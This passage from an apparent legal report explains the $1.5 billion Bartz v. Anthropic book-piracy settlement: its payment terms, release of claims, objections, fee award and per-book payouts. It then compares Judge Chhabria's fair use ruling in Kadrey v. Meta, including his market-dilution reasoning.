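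The parties also had until 29 August to finish gathering facts and exchange their first expert reports, and Alsup was due to resolve disputes about which of Anthropic's communications with its lawyers were confidential. The company had handed over more than 1.6 million pages since certification. A trial would have made its executives explain the downloads to a jury, but how much this influenced the decision to settle is unknown.

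A second mediator, the former federal judge Layn Phillips, supervised the talks in August. The sides signed a binding outline of the settlement on 25 August, the same day the authors' lawyers filed their opposition to the emergency motion. The Ninth Circuit had not ruled on that motion or on the petition against certification.

### What the authors could have lost

The authors had the stronger case on the pirated library, but they could still have ended up with nothing. A jury might have accepted Anthropic's account of how it used the files, or Alsup might have changed his mind about fair use after seeing the full evidence. The award could have fallen to $200 per work if Anthropic had proved innocent infringement, which was unlikely but which Alsup had not ruled out.

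An appeals court would also have reconsidered the fair use question without having to accept Alsup's legal conclusion. Before his ruling, no court had recognised, on a full set of evidence, a claim against an AI company for acquiring pirated works. Daily Journal reported that Nelson told him this was "a new area of law" and might be vulnerable on appeal.

The authors also risked losing the class. If the Ninth Circuit had reversed the certification, the three plaintiffs could have continued with their own books, but other owners would have needed to sue separately. Alsup thought the main issues posed almost no risk to the class, but he said disputes over ownership could still lead him to cancel it.

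Even if the authors had won a huge award, they might not have kept all of it. A judge can reduce an award that grossly exceeds the evidence, and the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits damages that are wildly out of proportion to the wrong. Martínez-Olguín quoted a judge who had warned, in an earlier decision about a Facebook privacy settlement, that a multibillion-dollar verdict for a large class could raise this problem. A larger award per book would have given Anthropic a stronger argument for a reduction.

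These warnings come partly from lawyers and judges explaining why a settlement deserved approval, who would be expected to stress the dangers of a trial. Before the settlement, the authors' lawyers had told the Ninth Circuit that Anthropic's fears were exaggerated. But the legal uncertainty was real, and appeals could have delayed payment for years. To authors who thought they had an even chance of winning, a settlement of $3,109 a book was worth about as much as a possible verdict of $6,200 a book, before allowing for the delay.

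### How the split ruling affected the price

The settlement paid only for claims over the pirated library. If Alsup had accepted that the downloads were simply part of training, he would have excused them too, leaving the plaintiffs no claim to bring on behalf of a class. If an appeals court had reversed his ruling on the pirated copies, it could have thrown out even a verdict of billions.

The effect of Anthropic's win on training is harder to estimate. The statutory range for the listed books would have been the same if the training had also been unlawful, because each book could bring only one award. But a jury might have chosen a higher amount within that range, since Anthropic would have infringed the books both by keeping them and by using them to build a commercial product.

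The training ruling made a bigger difference to books that Anthropic had bought but not pirated. If an appeals court had reversed it, the owners of those books could have sued over the training copies, even if the scans remained lawful. If 500,000 such books had met the registration rules, they would have added $375 million to Anthropic's possible damages at the ordinary minimum, or $75 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement. The authors would still have had to persuade a judge to certify a class covering those books.

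A reversal would also have let authors seek licence fees or a share of the profits from Claude, and Anthropic might have faced new claims each time it trained a model on their books. The cost of the pirated library was limited by comparison, because Anthropic had stopped downloading from pirate sites in 2022. The settlement ended the case before the authors could appeal the training ruling, so Anthropic kept the part of the decision that mattered most to its future business.

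## What the $1.5 billion settlement covers

Anthropic and the authors signed the full *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) on 5 September 2025, eleven days after agreeing on an outline. Anthropic promised to pay $1.5 billion plus interest and to destroy its LibGen and PiLiMi files. In return, the owners of the books on the Works List gave up their claims over how Anthropic had acquired and copied those books, including for training.

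### The fund and the payment dates

Anthropic pays the money into a fund and gets none of it back unless the whole settlement fails. If some copyright owners don't claim their share, it goes to those who do. Anthropic therefore pays the same amount however many people claim, so it has no financial reason to discourage claims.

The agreement divides the $1.5 billion into four instalments:

| Instalment | Due |
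|---|---|
| $300 million | Within five business days of preliminary approval, which came on 25 September 2025 |
| $300 million | Within five business days of final approval, which came on 20 July 2026 |
| $450 million | By 25 September 2026, or earlier if Anthropic raised enough new money |
| $450 million | By 25 September 2027, or earlier if it did so again |

"Enough new money" meant at least $5 billion from selling preferred shares or at least $10 billion from a stock market listing. In March 2026, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser told the court that the first such financing had already happened, which made the third instalment due within 30 days of final approval. Anthropic paid it on 19 August, according to a report by the authors' lawyers cited in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Another financing or a listing that met its threshold would make the last instalment due within 30 days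 of closing.

If Anthropic pays more than 30 days late, it owes interest at nine percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, and after 90 days the entire remaining balance becomes due. These terms gave the owners some protection, since they had agreed to wait up to two years for payment from a company that was losing money.

The fund comes to about $3,109 per listed book before administrative costs and lawyers' fees. The agreement let the lawyers ask for up to 25 percent, which would have been about $777 a book. Every book gets the same amount, whether it is a bestseller or long out of print. Alsup considered this fair because Anthropic had pirated all the books in the same way.

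### Why Alsup nearly rejected it

The first hearing was on 8 September 2025. The evening before, Alsup wrote that he was "disappointed" that the two sides had left "important questions" for later. They had not finished the list of books or decided how to notify the copyright owners. At the hearing he called the agreement "nowhere close to complete" and said he felt "misled", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Judge Blasts $1.5 Billion AI Copyright Settlement* (2025). Publishers Weekly's *Judge Delays Preliminary Approval in Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2025) adds that the parties had left some of these decisions to a working group of authors and publishers. Alsup wanted those decisions confirmed well before the group's deadline of 10 October.

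He complained mostly about the process, not the amount. He said that class members often "get the shaft" because their lawyers stop caring once they have agreed on the money. He also worried that the Authors Guild and the Association of American Publishers were working behind the scenes and might pressure authors into accepting a deal they did not fully understand. And he wanted to protect Anthropic from paying $1.5 billion and then facing more lawsuits over the same downloads. He postponed his decision, and Fortune's *‘We’ll see if I can hold my nose and approve it’* (2025) reports him saying he would see if he could "hold [his] nose and approve it".

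The publishers' association replied that Alsup did not understand the industry. Its chief executive, Maria Pallante, said the claims process he seemed to have in mind would be "unworkable" and would lead to years of litigation between authors and publishers. Her concern was reasonable for ownership disputes, which Alsup at first wanted to send to state courts. He later agreed that a special master, a neutral court-appointed lawyer, could settle them privately as long as class members knew about the arrangement.

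After the hearing, Alsup sent the two sides 34 questions, which they answered in 53 pages. They finished the Works List and filed a plan for dividing the money. They also agreed that every listed book met the rules on registration, publication and downloading, so claimants had to prove only that they owned the rights. The authors' lawyers had promised at the first hearing to take their fees as class members were paid, rather than as Anthropic paid into the fund.

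Alsup gave preliminary approval on 25 September. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025) quotes him calling the settlement "fair". Preliminary approval meant the settlement was likely to win final approval and the lawyers could start notifying owners. In his written opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 17 October, he ordered further changes to the notices, such as removing language that seemed to guarantee payment.

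### Sharing the payment between author and publisher

When an author and a publisher both own an interest in a book, they have to share its payment. For most books, they can choose an even split on the claim form, which would give each about $1,550 before costs. Alsup expected most publishing contracts to produce the same result. Anyone whose contract sets different shares can claim those instead.

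The claim form offers no default split for textbooks and other educational works because their contracts vary too much. Claimants must instead state in good faith what percentage each owner should receive. This lets the split follow each contract, but it makes a textbook author's payment harder to predict.

If one owner files a claim and names another, the administrator pays each their share, even if the second owner never files. But if either owner opts out, the book leaves the settlement for both. An owner could have opted out and then demanded money from the other to bring the book back in, so Alsup banned such deals and had the notice warn owners that any such demand would be reported to the court.

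All three class representatives were authors or their companies. Alsup acknowledged that having no publisher among them might be a problem, but he expected any conflict to come up during the claims process.

### Which claims did the owners give up?

Alsup had certified the class only for the pirated downloads, but the settlement releases Anthropic from a wider set of claims. These cover its past torrenting, scanning, keeping and use of the listed books, including use in training and developing models. An owner who stayed in the settlement therefore cannot sue Anthropic over past training on a listed book, even if an appeals court later decides in another case that such training is unlawful.

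The release also covers "uploading and seeding". People who download with BitTorrent often send pieces of the same files to other users, which may violate a copyright owner's separate right to distribute the work. The authors had sued only over reproduction, but the release protects Anthropic from claims over this kind of distribution too.

The lawyers' summary in their motion for final approval is too narrow. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser wrote that class members were giving up only claims arising from "past torrenting", but the agreement's sentence on torrenting also lists scanning and training.

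Even so, the release covers only books on the Works List and only conduct up to 25 August 2025, when the two sides signed their outline. It protects Anthropic, its subsidiaries and their staff, but no other company that may have copied the same books. It also excludes all claims about what Claude writes, whatever the date. The *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC Notice* sent to class members also states that they keep their claims over AI output.

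Suppose Anthropic downloaded a listed novel from LibGen in 2021, and Claude reproduced a whole chapter of it for a customer in 2024. The novelist has given up any claim over the download but can still sue over the chapter, even though both happened before August 2025.

The agreement gives Anthropic no licence for future use, as Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) stresses. If Anthropic copied the same novel into a new training set in 2026, the novelist could sue over that too. But Anthropic could again argue fair use, and Alsup's June ruling would support it. If other courts agree with him, Anthropic can keep training on a scan of the novel without paying the novelist anything more.

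The agreement is less clear about models that Anthropic trained before the cut-off and still runs. The owners have released their claims over the training, but copying the model onto another server now would happen after the cut-off. That copying could infringe only if the model itself contained a copy of the book, which Alsup assumed without deciding.

### How the rejected Google Books settlement differed

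Alsup compared the agreement with an earlier proposed settlement of the litigation over Google's book scanning. In 2011, Judge Denny Chin in New York rejected that settlement because it would have released future claims. In a class action, such a release binds even people who never respond to the notice, so it can work like a licence from owners who never agreed to one. With the same kind of release, Anthropic could have kept copying nearly half a million books after a single payment.

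He also noted that about $3,000 a book was roughly ten times the most the Google settlement would have paid. The comparison is loose because Google had scanned library books, while Anthropic had taken pirated copies. The Google case may be a better argument for settling because of what happened next. After Chin rejected the deal, the authors continued their lawsuit and lost.

### The files Anthropic must destroy

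Anthropic had to destroy the original LibGen and PiLiMi files, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of the final judgment of 20 July 2026. It also had to confirm the destruction in writing to the authors' lawyers. The wording on copies is broad enough to include the cleaned and tokenized versions that engineers made for training.

An exception covers files that Anthropic has a legal duty to preserve, for example as evidence in another lawsuit. The agreement mentions one, *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, but does not specify whether Anthropic must keep any of the book files for it. Anthropic may also keep its scans of printed books, including scans of the same titles. It had told Alsup that it used the LibGen books to stop Claude from reciting copyrighted text, and it could presumably use the scans for that instead.

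The agreement does not require Anthropic to destroy Books3, which Alsup had left out of the class, and it does not mention deleting models. If a model trained on LibGen contained compressed copies of the books, as the authors had argued, a copyright owner might say that the model was itself a copy Anthropic had to destroy. But Anthropic stated in the agreement that it had not trained any commercial models on these files.

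### Were the files used to train Claude?

In the agreement, Anthropic formally states that neither LibGen nor PiLiMi, "nor any portions of those datasets", was in the training corpus of any commercially released language model. This seems to conflict with Judge Alsup's fair use order, in which he found that the company had used parts of both collections to train models.

Both can be true, because Alsup did not say that Anthropic had released those models. AI companies train many models only for research, and Anthropic could have used such models to compare different selections of books. The dates also allow for this explanation, since Anthropic downloaded LibGen in June 2021 but did not release Claude until March 2023.

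Anthropic could have used other copies of the authors' own books in a commercial model. It had scanned printed copies of all nine, and five were also in Books3, which the statement does not mention. Anthropic had confirmed using the Pile, which included Books3, for Claude. The authors' lawyers therefore went further than the agreement when they told the court that Anthropic had used no copies of "the pirated books" in any released model.

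The statement also covers only the training corpus. Anthropic could have learned from experiments with LibGen which kinds of books improve a model, then bought similar books to train Claude. In that case, the pirated files would have helped the commercial product without being part of its training data.

No court has tested the statement. The authors' lawyers had some means of checking it through an agreed procedure for inspecting training data, but in June 2025 the two sides were still arguing over the spreadsheet of training data that Anthropic had taken back. Judge Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the statement in her final approval order when she rejected requests for further restrictions on Anthropic, without examining whether it was true.

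If it was false, the owners might still have trouble suing over the training. The release covers past training on listed books, and the owners gave up claims they did not yet know about. They would probably have to argue that Anthropic had broken the agreement or misled them into signing it.

Anthropic apparently did not use LibGen or PiLiMi to train any version of Claude that it sold. If so, that weakens the defence it had planned to use at trial, because the company had argued that it needed the pirated books to develop its models. Anthropic could have answered that training research models also counts, but it would have had a harder time explaining why it kept millions of files for years.

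### No precedent and no appeal

A settlement is a contract, so it sets no precedent. In this one, Anthropic does not admit that it broke the law, and the copyright owners do not accept that its downloading, scanning or training was lawful. The agreement also bars anyone, as far as the law allows, from using it as evidence that Anthropic is liable in another case.

The settlement also means that the authors can no longer appeal Alsup's June 2025 decision on training in this case, and Anthropic can't appeal what he wrote about the pirated library. The ruling remains the opinion of one district judge, which other judges may follow or reject.

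The price may still influence other cases. Bloomberg Government reported that the lawyers described $3,000 a book as a potential benchmark for claims against other AI companies. But Anthropic agreed to it about three months before a trial over hundreds of thousands of registered works, and its own messages showed that staff knew the books were pirated. A company facing weaker evidence or a smaller class would have less reason to pay as much.

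## Claims, objections and payments in 2026

Copyright owners had until 30 March 2026 to claim a share of the fund. By 16 April they had filed claims for 440,490 of the 482,460 books on the Works List, or 91.3 percent, according to Judge Martínez-Olguín's final approval order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She counted 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 books.

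### Works, claims and claimants

Eleven days before the deadline, claims covered only 54 percent of the works on the list. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), a post on a blog that warns writers about scams, quotes the lawyers' count of 99,450 claims for 264,809 works. An owner can cover many books with one claim form, and an author and a publisher can each file a claim for the same book.

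Reuters' *Thousands of authors seek share of Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026) cited a court filing for its figure of nearly 120,000 authors and other copyright holders. That is probably the number of claims, not people, since it is consistent with the 99,450 claims the lawyers had reported in March. There may be slightly fewer claimants, because at least one owner filed twice. More people than the claimants could be paid, because the administrator also pays co-owners named on someone else's claim.

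If the figure counts claims, about 20,000 arrived between the two counts, while the number of claimed books rose by more than 175,000. That is almost nine books per new claim, compared with fewer than three before, so publishers and other rights holders with many books probably filed late. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) mentions the Guild's effort to remind authors, which may explain a larger share of the new claims than of the newly claimed books.

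The 91.3 percent is a share of books, and one publisher can claim thousands of them, which weakens the Guild's comparison with a typical class-action claims rate of around 10 percent. The settlement administrator, JND Legal Administration, sent notices to 594,945 potential class members, so 120,000 claims would be about one for every five recipients. That is still a high response, especially as some recipients may not have owned any rights.

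### Late requests to opt out

Owners who wanted to keep their right to sue had to opt out by 9 February. Martínez-Olguín accepted late requests only from people with a good excuse, and two people qualified. One was Laura Esquivel, whom Turnpage's *Advisory Proposals* identifies as the Mexican author of *Como agua para chocolate*. Esquivel heard about the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline, then had a stroke before she could send the form. The other was her nephew and co-author, Castells, who was a week late.

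The judge refused the remaining requests to opt out, including one from Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer. The administrator had mailed him three notices, and in April he had asked his publisher about the settlement, but he did not try to opt out until 30 June.

### Was the sum too low?

Judge Martínez-Olguín considered 54 objections and comments. About 20 of the objectors thought $1.5 billion was too little. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that some compared the settlement with the most a jury could have awarded for each book. The judge replied that they had not realistically weighed the risks of a trial. She also refused one objector's request to make both sides go to trial.

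AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* summarises another objection, that AI companies would learn from the deal that settling over mass piracy is cheaper than buying licences. The judge did not answer this directly in the order. A judge reviewing a class settlement has to decide whether it is fair to the class, and it can be fair to class members without deterring anyone else from piracy.

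Veltman (2026) reported in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some authors were disappointed with about $3,100 a title, which they saw as small compensation for the continuing threat from AI companies. Other objectors asked for limits on what Anthropic could do next, including deleting its models and crediting sources in Claude's answers. Martínez-Olguín said these requests went beyond the settlement.

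### Books that were left out

Nearly 30 objectors challenged the limits of the Works List or asked for more books to be added. The objectors included eight Italian publishers, among them Garzanti and Longanesi. The judge answered that people whose books were not on the list had no standing (the legal right to object) because they were not class members, and that they kept their own claims against Anthropic.

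Those claims are worth little without statutory damages, but Anthropic had no reason to volunteer for a much longer list, because it had agreed to pay $3,000 for each book on the list beyond the first 500,000.

Some authors may be able to recover the money from their publishers instead. Writer Beware quotes Macmillan as promising that, if an author was excluded from the settlement because Macmillan failed to register their book, it will pay them what they would have received. The Authors Guild has urged other publishers to do the same, and says authors may be able to sue for breach if their contract required the publisher to register the book and it didn't.

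Group registration caused a separate problem, because one registration number on the Works List can cover several books. According to AI Law Wiki, one objector said that more than 40 books had counted as one work. At about $3,100 a work, registering them separately could have brought around $125,000.

Martínez-Olguín treated this as another request to add works to the list. That does not fully answer the complaint. If the books' shared registration number is on the list, the order does not explain whether the author gave up claims over all of them or only one.

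### Were publishers entitled to a share?

Bishop (2026), a law professor outside the class, made the most far-reaching criticism in *Objection to Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*. She argued that copyright law and book contracts entitle authors to all the money. She also accused publishers of using a hidden fee-sharing arrangement with the class's lawyers to get themselves included in the settlement. The Authors Guild disputed her account.

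Lea Bishop asked the court to suspend the class's lawyers during an ethics investigation, appoint other lawyers for the authors, and let her submit arguments on publishers' rights and on the excluded books. She did not want the court to reject the $1.5 billion. She also moved to unseal her objection and those of others, and the class's lawyers did not oppose that motion, according to an *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) of 8 April. The judge would not let her speak at the hearing because she was not a class member, and the final order struck all objections from people outside the class.

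Bishop's claim about publishers seems too strong as a general rule. The class includes both legal and beneficial owners, and the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* points out that a publisher with an exclusive licence is a legal owner. Her argument is more persuasive for books whose rights have returned to the author, because the former publisher may no longer own any right that Anthropic infringed.

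Bishop and another objector also complained that the process for resolving disputes left out authors' agents and that the special master, Theodore Cheng, would favour publishers. Martínez-Olguín responded that the court had checked Cheng's credentials and his statement that he had no conflicts of interest. She also found no sign of collusion in the settlement, but she did not examine Bishop's wider argument about who should receive the money.

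### Did the notices reach authors?

Some objectors complained that the notices came too late or encouraged owners to file a claim instead of opting out. One pointed out that many court records were sealed until 21 January 2026, less than three weeks before the final opt-out deadline. The judge replied that Alsup's main rulings had been public throughout and that the court had reviewed the notice in detail several times. The notice also gave the full range of statutory damages.

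She judged whether notice had reached enough people by the share of books for which the administrator had sent at least one notice that did not come back as undeliverable, which was 99.5 percent. For some of those books, the notice may have reached the publisher but not the author. The administrator sent such a notice to 506,194 of the 594,945 people and companies, or about 85 percent. This is still within the 70 to 95 percent that the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, considers reasonable.

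### How the judge cut the lawyers' fees

Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser first asked for $300 million, or 20 percent of the fund. Writer Beware reports that a quarter of this would have gone to other law firms that had joined the work. Alsup strongly opposed the request. Shortly before he retired, he wrote a *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) to guide his successor. In March 2026 the two firms reduced their request to $187.5 million.

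Martínez-Olguín awarded the lawyers $101,561,111. Courts in the Ninth Circuit often start from 25 percent of a settlement, but she thought a percentage of a fund this large would give the lawyers a windfall. She instead used the lodestar method, which multiplies the lawyers' hours by their hourly rates. The two firms reported 22,490.6 hours and expected to work another 11,891, at rates from $550 to $2,250. This came to $27,082,963, and the award was 3.75 times that amount.

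Judges can increase a lodestar to reward good results and to compensate lawyers for the risk of not being paid. The $187.5 million request was 6.92 times the lodestar, and the judge noted that multipliers in the Ninth Circuit generally range from one to four. She chose 3.75, citing the size of the settlement, the quality of the work and the novelty of the case. The award is nearly 6.8 percent of the fund, or about $2,950 an hour, counting hours the lawyers had not yet worked.

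Because of those future hours, she is withholding a tenth of the award until the lawyers report how the money was distributed. She can reduce the fee if they worked less than they predicted. She gave nothing to lawyers the court had not appointed, and gave the three class representatives $15,000 each instead of the requested $50,000.

Compared with the $187.5 million request, the lower fee leaves about $195 more for each claimed book.

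### What one book earns

The payment for a book depends on what is left after costs and on how many books owners have claimed. The table uses the amounts in the final approval order and the April count, and leaves out interest:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' past expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for future costs, including the administrator | −$18,220,000 |
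| Awards to class representatives | −$45,000 |
| **Left for copyright owners** | **$1,377,538,692** |
| **Each of 440,490 claimed books** | **$3,127** |
| Author's half under an even split | $1,564 |
| Publisher's half under an even split | $1,564 |

The allocation plan that Martínez-Olguín approved gives each validly claimed book an equal share, which its owners then divide. Two co-authors with a publisher would normally get about $782 each, while a self-published author would keep the full $3,127.

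The high claims rate made each share smaller. With the same deductions, each book would have earned about $5,200 if claims had stopped at the March total, and about $2,855 if owners had claimed every book on the list.

The final amount will differ a little from $3,127. Writer Beware reports that the claims rate had reached 92.77 percent by the hearing on 14 May, which would lower the figure to about $3,078. Interest will raise it, and so could any unspent part of the reserve, since the lawyers need the court's permission to spend it. If money remains after the payments, the plan is to share it among class members again unless this would cost too much. Any final balance would go to a suitable outside recipient, with the court's approval.

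The first payment was $2,203.56 a book, which the Authors Guild describes as approximately 70 percent. Anthropic's first three instalments total $1.05 billion, or 70 percent of the $1.5 billion settlement. Seventy percent of $3,127 a book is $2,189, before interest or later claims, which is within $15 of what owners received.

### Appeals and the first payments

The administrator could not pay anyone until the settlement's "effective date". Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that this date would come when the 30-day appeal period ended or, if someone appealed, when the courts had upheld the settlement or dismissed the appeal.

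Some law firms appealed in August, but only over fees. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Publishers' Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* (2026) reported that one appeal came from lawyers who had represented publishers' interests and received nothing. The blog noted that under the agreement, an appeal only about fees doesn't delay the effective date. Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026) counted two such notices. If the firms win, copyright owners might receive less, unless the court takes the firms' fees from the other lawyers' award.

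By September the parties agreed that the effective date had passed, as long as no court allowed a late appeal. PayAuthors, a site that follows AI copyright cases, reported in *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) that the parties expected to send the first payments by 15 November. No late appeal had stopped the payments by the end of November.

The payments missed the 15 November date. On 23 October the parties told the court that they expected to pay in the week of 23 November, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026). The money began arriving that week. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, cites a report in The Verge that the novelist Courtney Milan had been paid, and one in The Seattle Times that Wizards of the Coast was passing its share to the writers of about 400 Dungeons & Dragons books, even though the company owns the books outright.

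Faisal writes that the first round of payments covered nearly 450,000 books. The true figure is probably lower, because 450,000 is close to the total number of claimed books and the administrator did not pay for books whose owners disagreed about the split.

The rest of the money depends on Anthropic's last instalment of $450 million. The company's stock market listing on 19 November brought the due date forward from September 2027 to around 19 December 2026. The Authors Guild expects the administrator to pay the rest soon after that.

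### Disputes between co-owners

In early September the administrator sent claimants a summary of their claims, including who else had claimed each book and what share they wanted. Claimants could then change their shares on a website or try to reach an agreement. The administrator first gave them 30 days to send supporting information, then extended this to 60.

If they still disagree, the dispute goes to Cheng, who decides it according to the law. He keeps the publishing contracts and other submissions confidential, and his decision can't be appealed. The administrator holds the money for a disputed book in the settlement account until the owners agree or Cheng rules. The Authors Guild expected most simple errors, and disputes that involve only publishers, to be resolved in time for payment in December.

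Some people who worked on a book are not entitled to a share of the settlement. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ* gives the example of a translator who received only a flat fee, with no right to royalties or other continuing income.

Textbook authors face the hardest disputes because their claim forms have no default split. In October the Textbook and Academic Authors Association complained to the court that some publishers were claiming 85 to 95 percent of the payment for a book (PayAuthors, *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute*, 2026). On a payment of $3,127, that would leave the author $156 to $469.

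The association had heard from about three dozen claimants. It said many authors had missed the first email, no longer had their contracts and couldn't afford a lawyer. Others had lost changes they made on the website or didn't know how to take a dispute to Cheng. The association asked the court to make sure authors did not lose their share over a technical mistake. The court had not ruled on the request when PayAuthors reported it.

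The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website states that the 60 days are not a deadline for resolving every disagreement, which addresses one of these worries. But more time may not help an author who has lost the contract if the publisher still has a copy and a legal department that can interpret it.

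## How other courts have treated training on pirated books

Two days after Alsup's fair use ruling, Judge Chhabria (2025) of the same federal court decided a very similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, in favour of Meta, the owner of Facebook. He held that Meta had made fair use of thirteen authors' books when it downloaded them from pirate libraries and trained its Llama models on them. Unlike Alsup, he did not require the downloads to have their own justification. But he was less favourable to AI companies than Alsup on training. He thought that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in most cases, because the models could flood the market with competing work.

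### How Meta got its books

The plaintiffs, who sued in July 2023, included Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman, Junot Díaz and Ta-Nehisi Coates. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of their books.

Meta tried harder than Anthropic to license books first. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But individual authors, rather than publishers, had generally kept the right to license their books for AI training, and only one publisher gave Meta a price.

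In October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen to test whether books would improve its models, intending to license those books or similar ones if they did. In spring 2023, after the question was escalated to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the pirated copies instead. It dropped the licensing talks after confirming that LibGen contained most of what certain publishers could offer. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, which combines LibGen, Z-Library and other pirate libraries.

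Meta's conduct was not obviously better than Anthropic's. Both companies knowingly used pirate sites because buying or licensing books was slow. The results differed mostly because of the law each judge applied and the evidence each group of authors had gathered.

### Why Chhabria excused the downloads

Chhabria agreed with Alsup that downloading a book is a different use from training on it. But he held that a court must consider the download in light of its "ultimate, highly transformative purpose", which was to train Llama. He concluded that the download was transformative because the training was. He relied on the Google Books decision, in which the appeals court considered Google's scanning together with the search engine it was for, and he cited Alsup's order as taking the opposite view.

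The Kadrey authors argued that Meta could not claim fair use because it had never had an authorised copy. Chhabria replied that this "begs the question", since a fair use defence is meant to determine whether unauthorised copying was lawful. For example, he thought it would almost certainly be fair use for a researcher to download books from a pirate library to write an article about pirate libraries. He conceded that the researcher would find it harder than Meta to get the books elsewhere. That weakens the example, because Alsup's main complaint about Anthropic was that it could have bought its books.

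Chhabria thought the source of a copy could sometimes matter. It might show bad faith, although the law is unsettled on whether bad faith is relevant. He doubted that it should be, because a copier's motives don't affect whether the new work replaces the old one. A download might also help a pirate library keep operating, for example by bringing it advertising revenue, but the authors had no evidence that Meta's downloads had done this. Their lawyer suggested at the hearing that Meta's example would make pirate libraries more respectable, but admitted that nothing in the evidence showed it.

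The authors also argued that Meta had downloaded several copies of these collections and trained on only some of them, which is close to the argument that succeeded against Anthropic. Chhabria found that Meta had made every download they identified in order to train its models. He considered testing LibGen a reasonable first step, and the authors conceded that Meta had trained on later downloads that it had also compared with publishers' catalogues. For any other copies, they relied on an employee who did not know whether Meta had used every one.

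Alsup had much stronger evidence of a purpose other than training. Anthropic had kept books it had decided not to train on, and some engineers had made copies for other reasons. Chhabria might have objected to that too, so the two rulings conflict less than they first seem to.

Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about lost sales. Alsup held that each pirated copy displaced demand for the book. Chhabria considered the same argument in a footnote and wrote that the "loss of isolated sales to AI developers" could not outweigh such a transformative use. On Chhabria's view, Anthropic's best defence to the library claim would have been much stronger if it could prove that it kept the books only for training.

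### Why Meta won on training

Like Alsup, Chhabria found that training was highly transformative. He reasoned that people use the finished model for tasks such as editing emails, translating and writing code, whereas they read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education. Alsup had also compared a model to a reader, but Chhabria wrote that a model learns by predicting missing words and correcting itself billions or trillions of times, and that "this is not how a human reads a book".

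Chhabria also weighed commercial purpose, which Alsup had left out when he considered training. Meta expected generative AI to bring in $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over ten years. Chhabria counted this against the company, but it did not change his conclusion on the first factor. He found that the nature of the books favoured the authors and that the amount copied favoured Meta, because a whole book trains a model better than half of one.

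On the fourth factor, he considered three ways in which training might harm the market for a book:

- **The model might reproduce it.** Meta had trained Llama not to recite its sources. Even with prompts designed to extract the text, neither side's expert could get more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books.
- **The author might lose licence fees for training.** Like Alsup, Chhabria held that authors had no right to these fees.
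- **The model might help people write competing books.** This is market dilution. Chhabria thought it could have won the case, but the authors had hardly mentioned it.

The authors did not raise dilution in their complaint or their request for summary judgment. When Meta pointed out that they had no evidence of lost sales, they referred briefly to an expert's discussion of AI-written books on Amazon. Chhabria found that they had not shown whether Llama could write such books, whether those books would compete with their own, or how many sales they might lose. They also had not compared Llama with a model trained without copyrighted books.

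Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no noticeable effect on the plaintiffs' sales soon afterwards. This evidence is limited because it covers a short period and is a poor guide to the effect of better models. But the plaintiffs had no evidence to counter it, and Meta won. Chhabria admitted that the result might be "in significant tension with reality".

The Bartz authors warned about dilution in their first complaint, but Alsup held that this kind of harm did not count. Only one judge thought a dilution argument could win, and the authors in that judge's case barely made it.

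### How dilution could defeat fair use

The Supreme Court has said that the only harm that counts under the fourth factor is substitution, where people choose the new work in place of the original. Chhabria reasoned that this can happen even when the new work copies nothing, such as when someone buys a romance novel written by a language model instead of one by a human author.

Judges in earlier fair use cases had little reason to consider this. Most of those cases involved one original and one new work, and a single rival book does little damage to a market. Others, such as Google Books, involved a tool that could at most show people the originals. A language model can generate millions of new works, far faster than people can write them.

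Chhabria expected the harm to vary from book to book. He thought that readers would still look for Agatha Christie, but that AI-written books might stop "the next Agatha Christie" from being noticed. News articles, gardening guides, and typical romance and spy novels seemed especially vulnerable. Memoirs seemed safer, because people read them for the person who wrote them. By this reasoning, a thriller writer like Bartz would have had a better claim than Silverman, whose book in the case was a comic memoir.

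A model trained only on out-of-copyright books could also write competing novels, so even a vulnerable author would have to show how much worse that model would be at it. Chhabria thought it would be considerably worse, since models improve with more text and Meta's own staff had stressed the value of books. But this would be difficult to prove, because the companies hold most of the evidence and few authors could afford to train a second model for comparison.

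A company that lost on these grounds would not necessarily have to stop training. Chhabria expected AI companies to pay for licences, and he called the idea that rulings against them would halt the technology "ridiculous". He also allowed that a nonprofit's training for medical research might be fair use even if it caused some dilution, and that authors whose books face little competition from AI might still lose.

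His views on dilution do not bind other judges. His own decision did not depend on those views, because Meta would have won whether or not dilution counted. The decision also applies only to the thirteen plaintiffs, since he ruled before considering whether to certify a class.

### Each judge's best answer to the other

Chhabria's best answer to Alsup is that *Sega*, the case about copied game cartridges, does not excuse the competition that training makes possible. The copier in *Sega* wanted only to learn technical requirements, but a language model writes better because it has learned from authors' choice and arrangement of words, which copyright protects.

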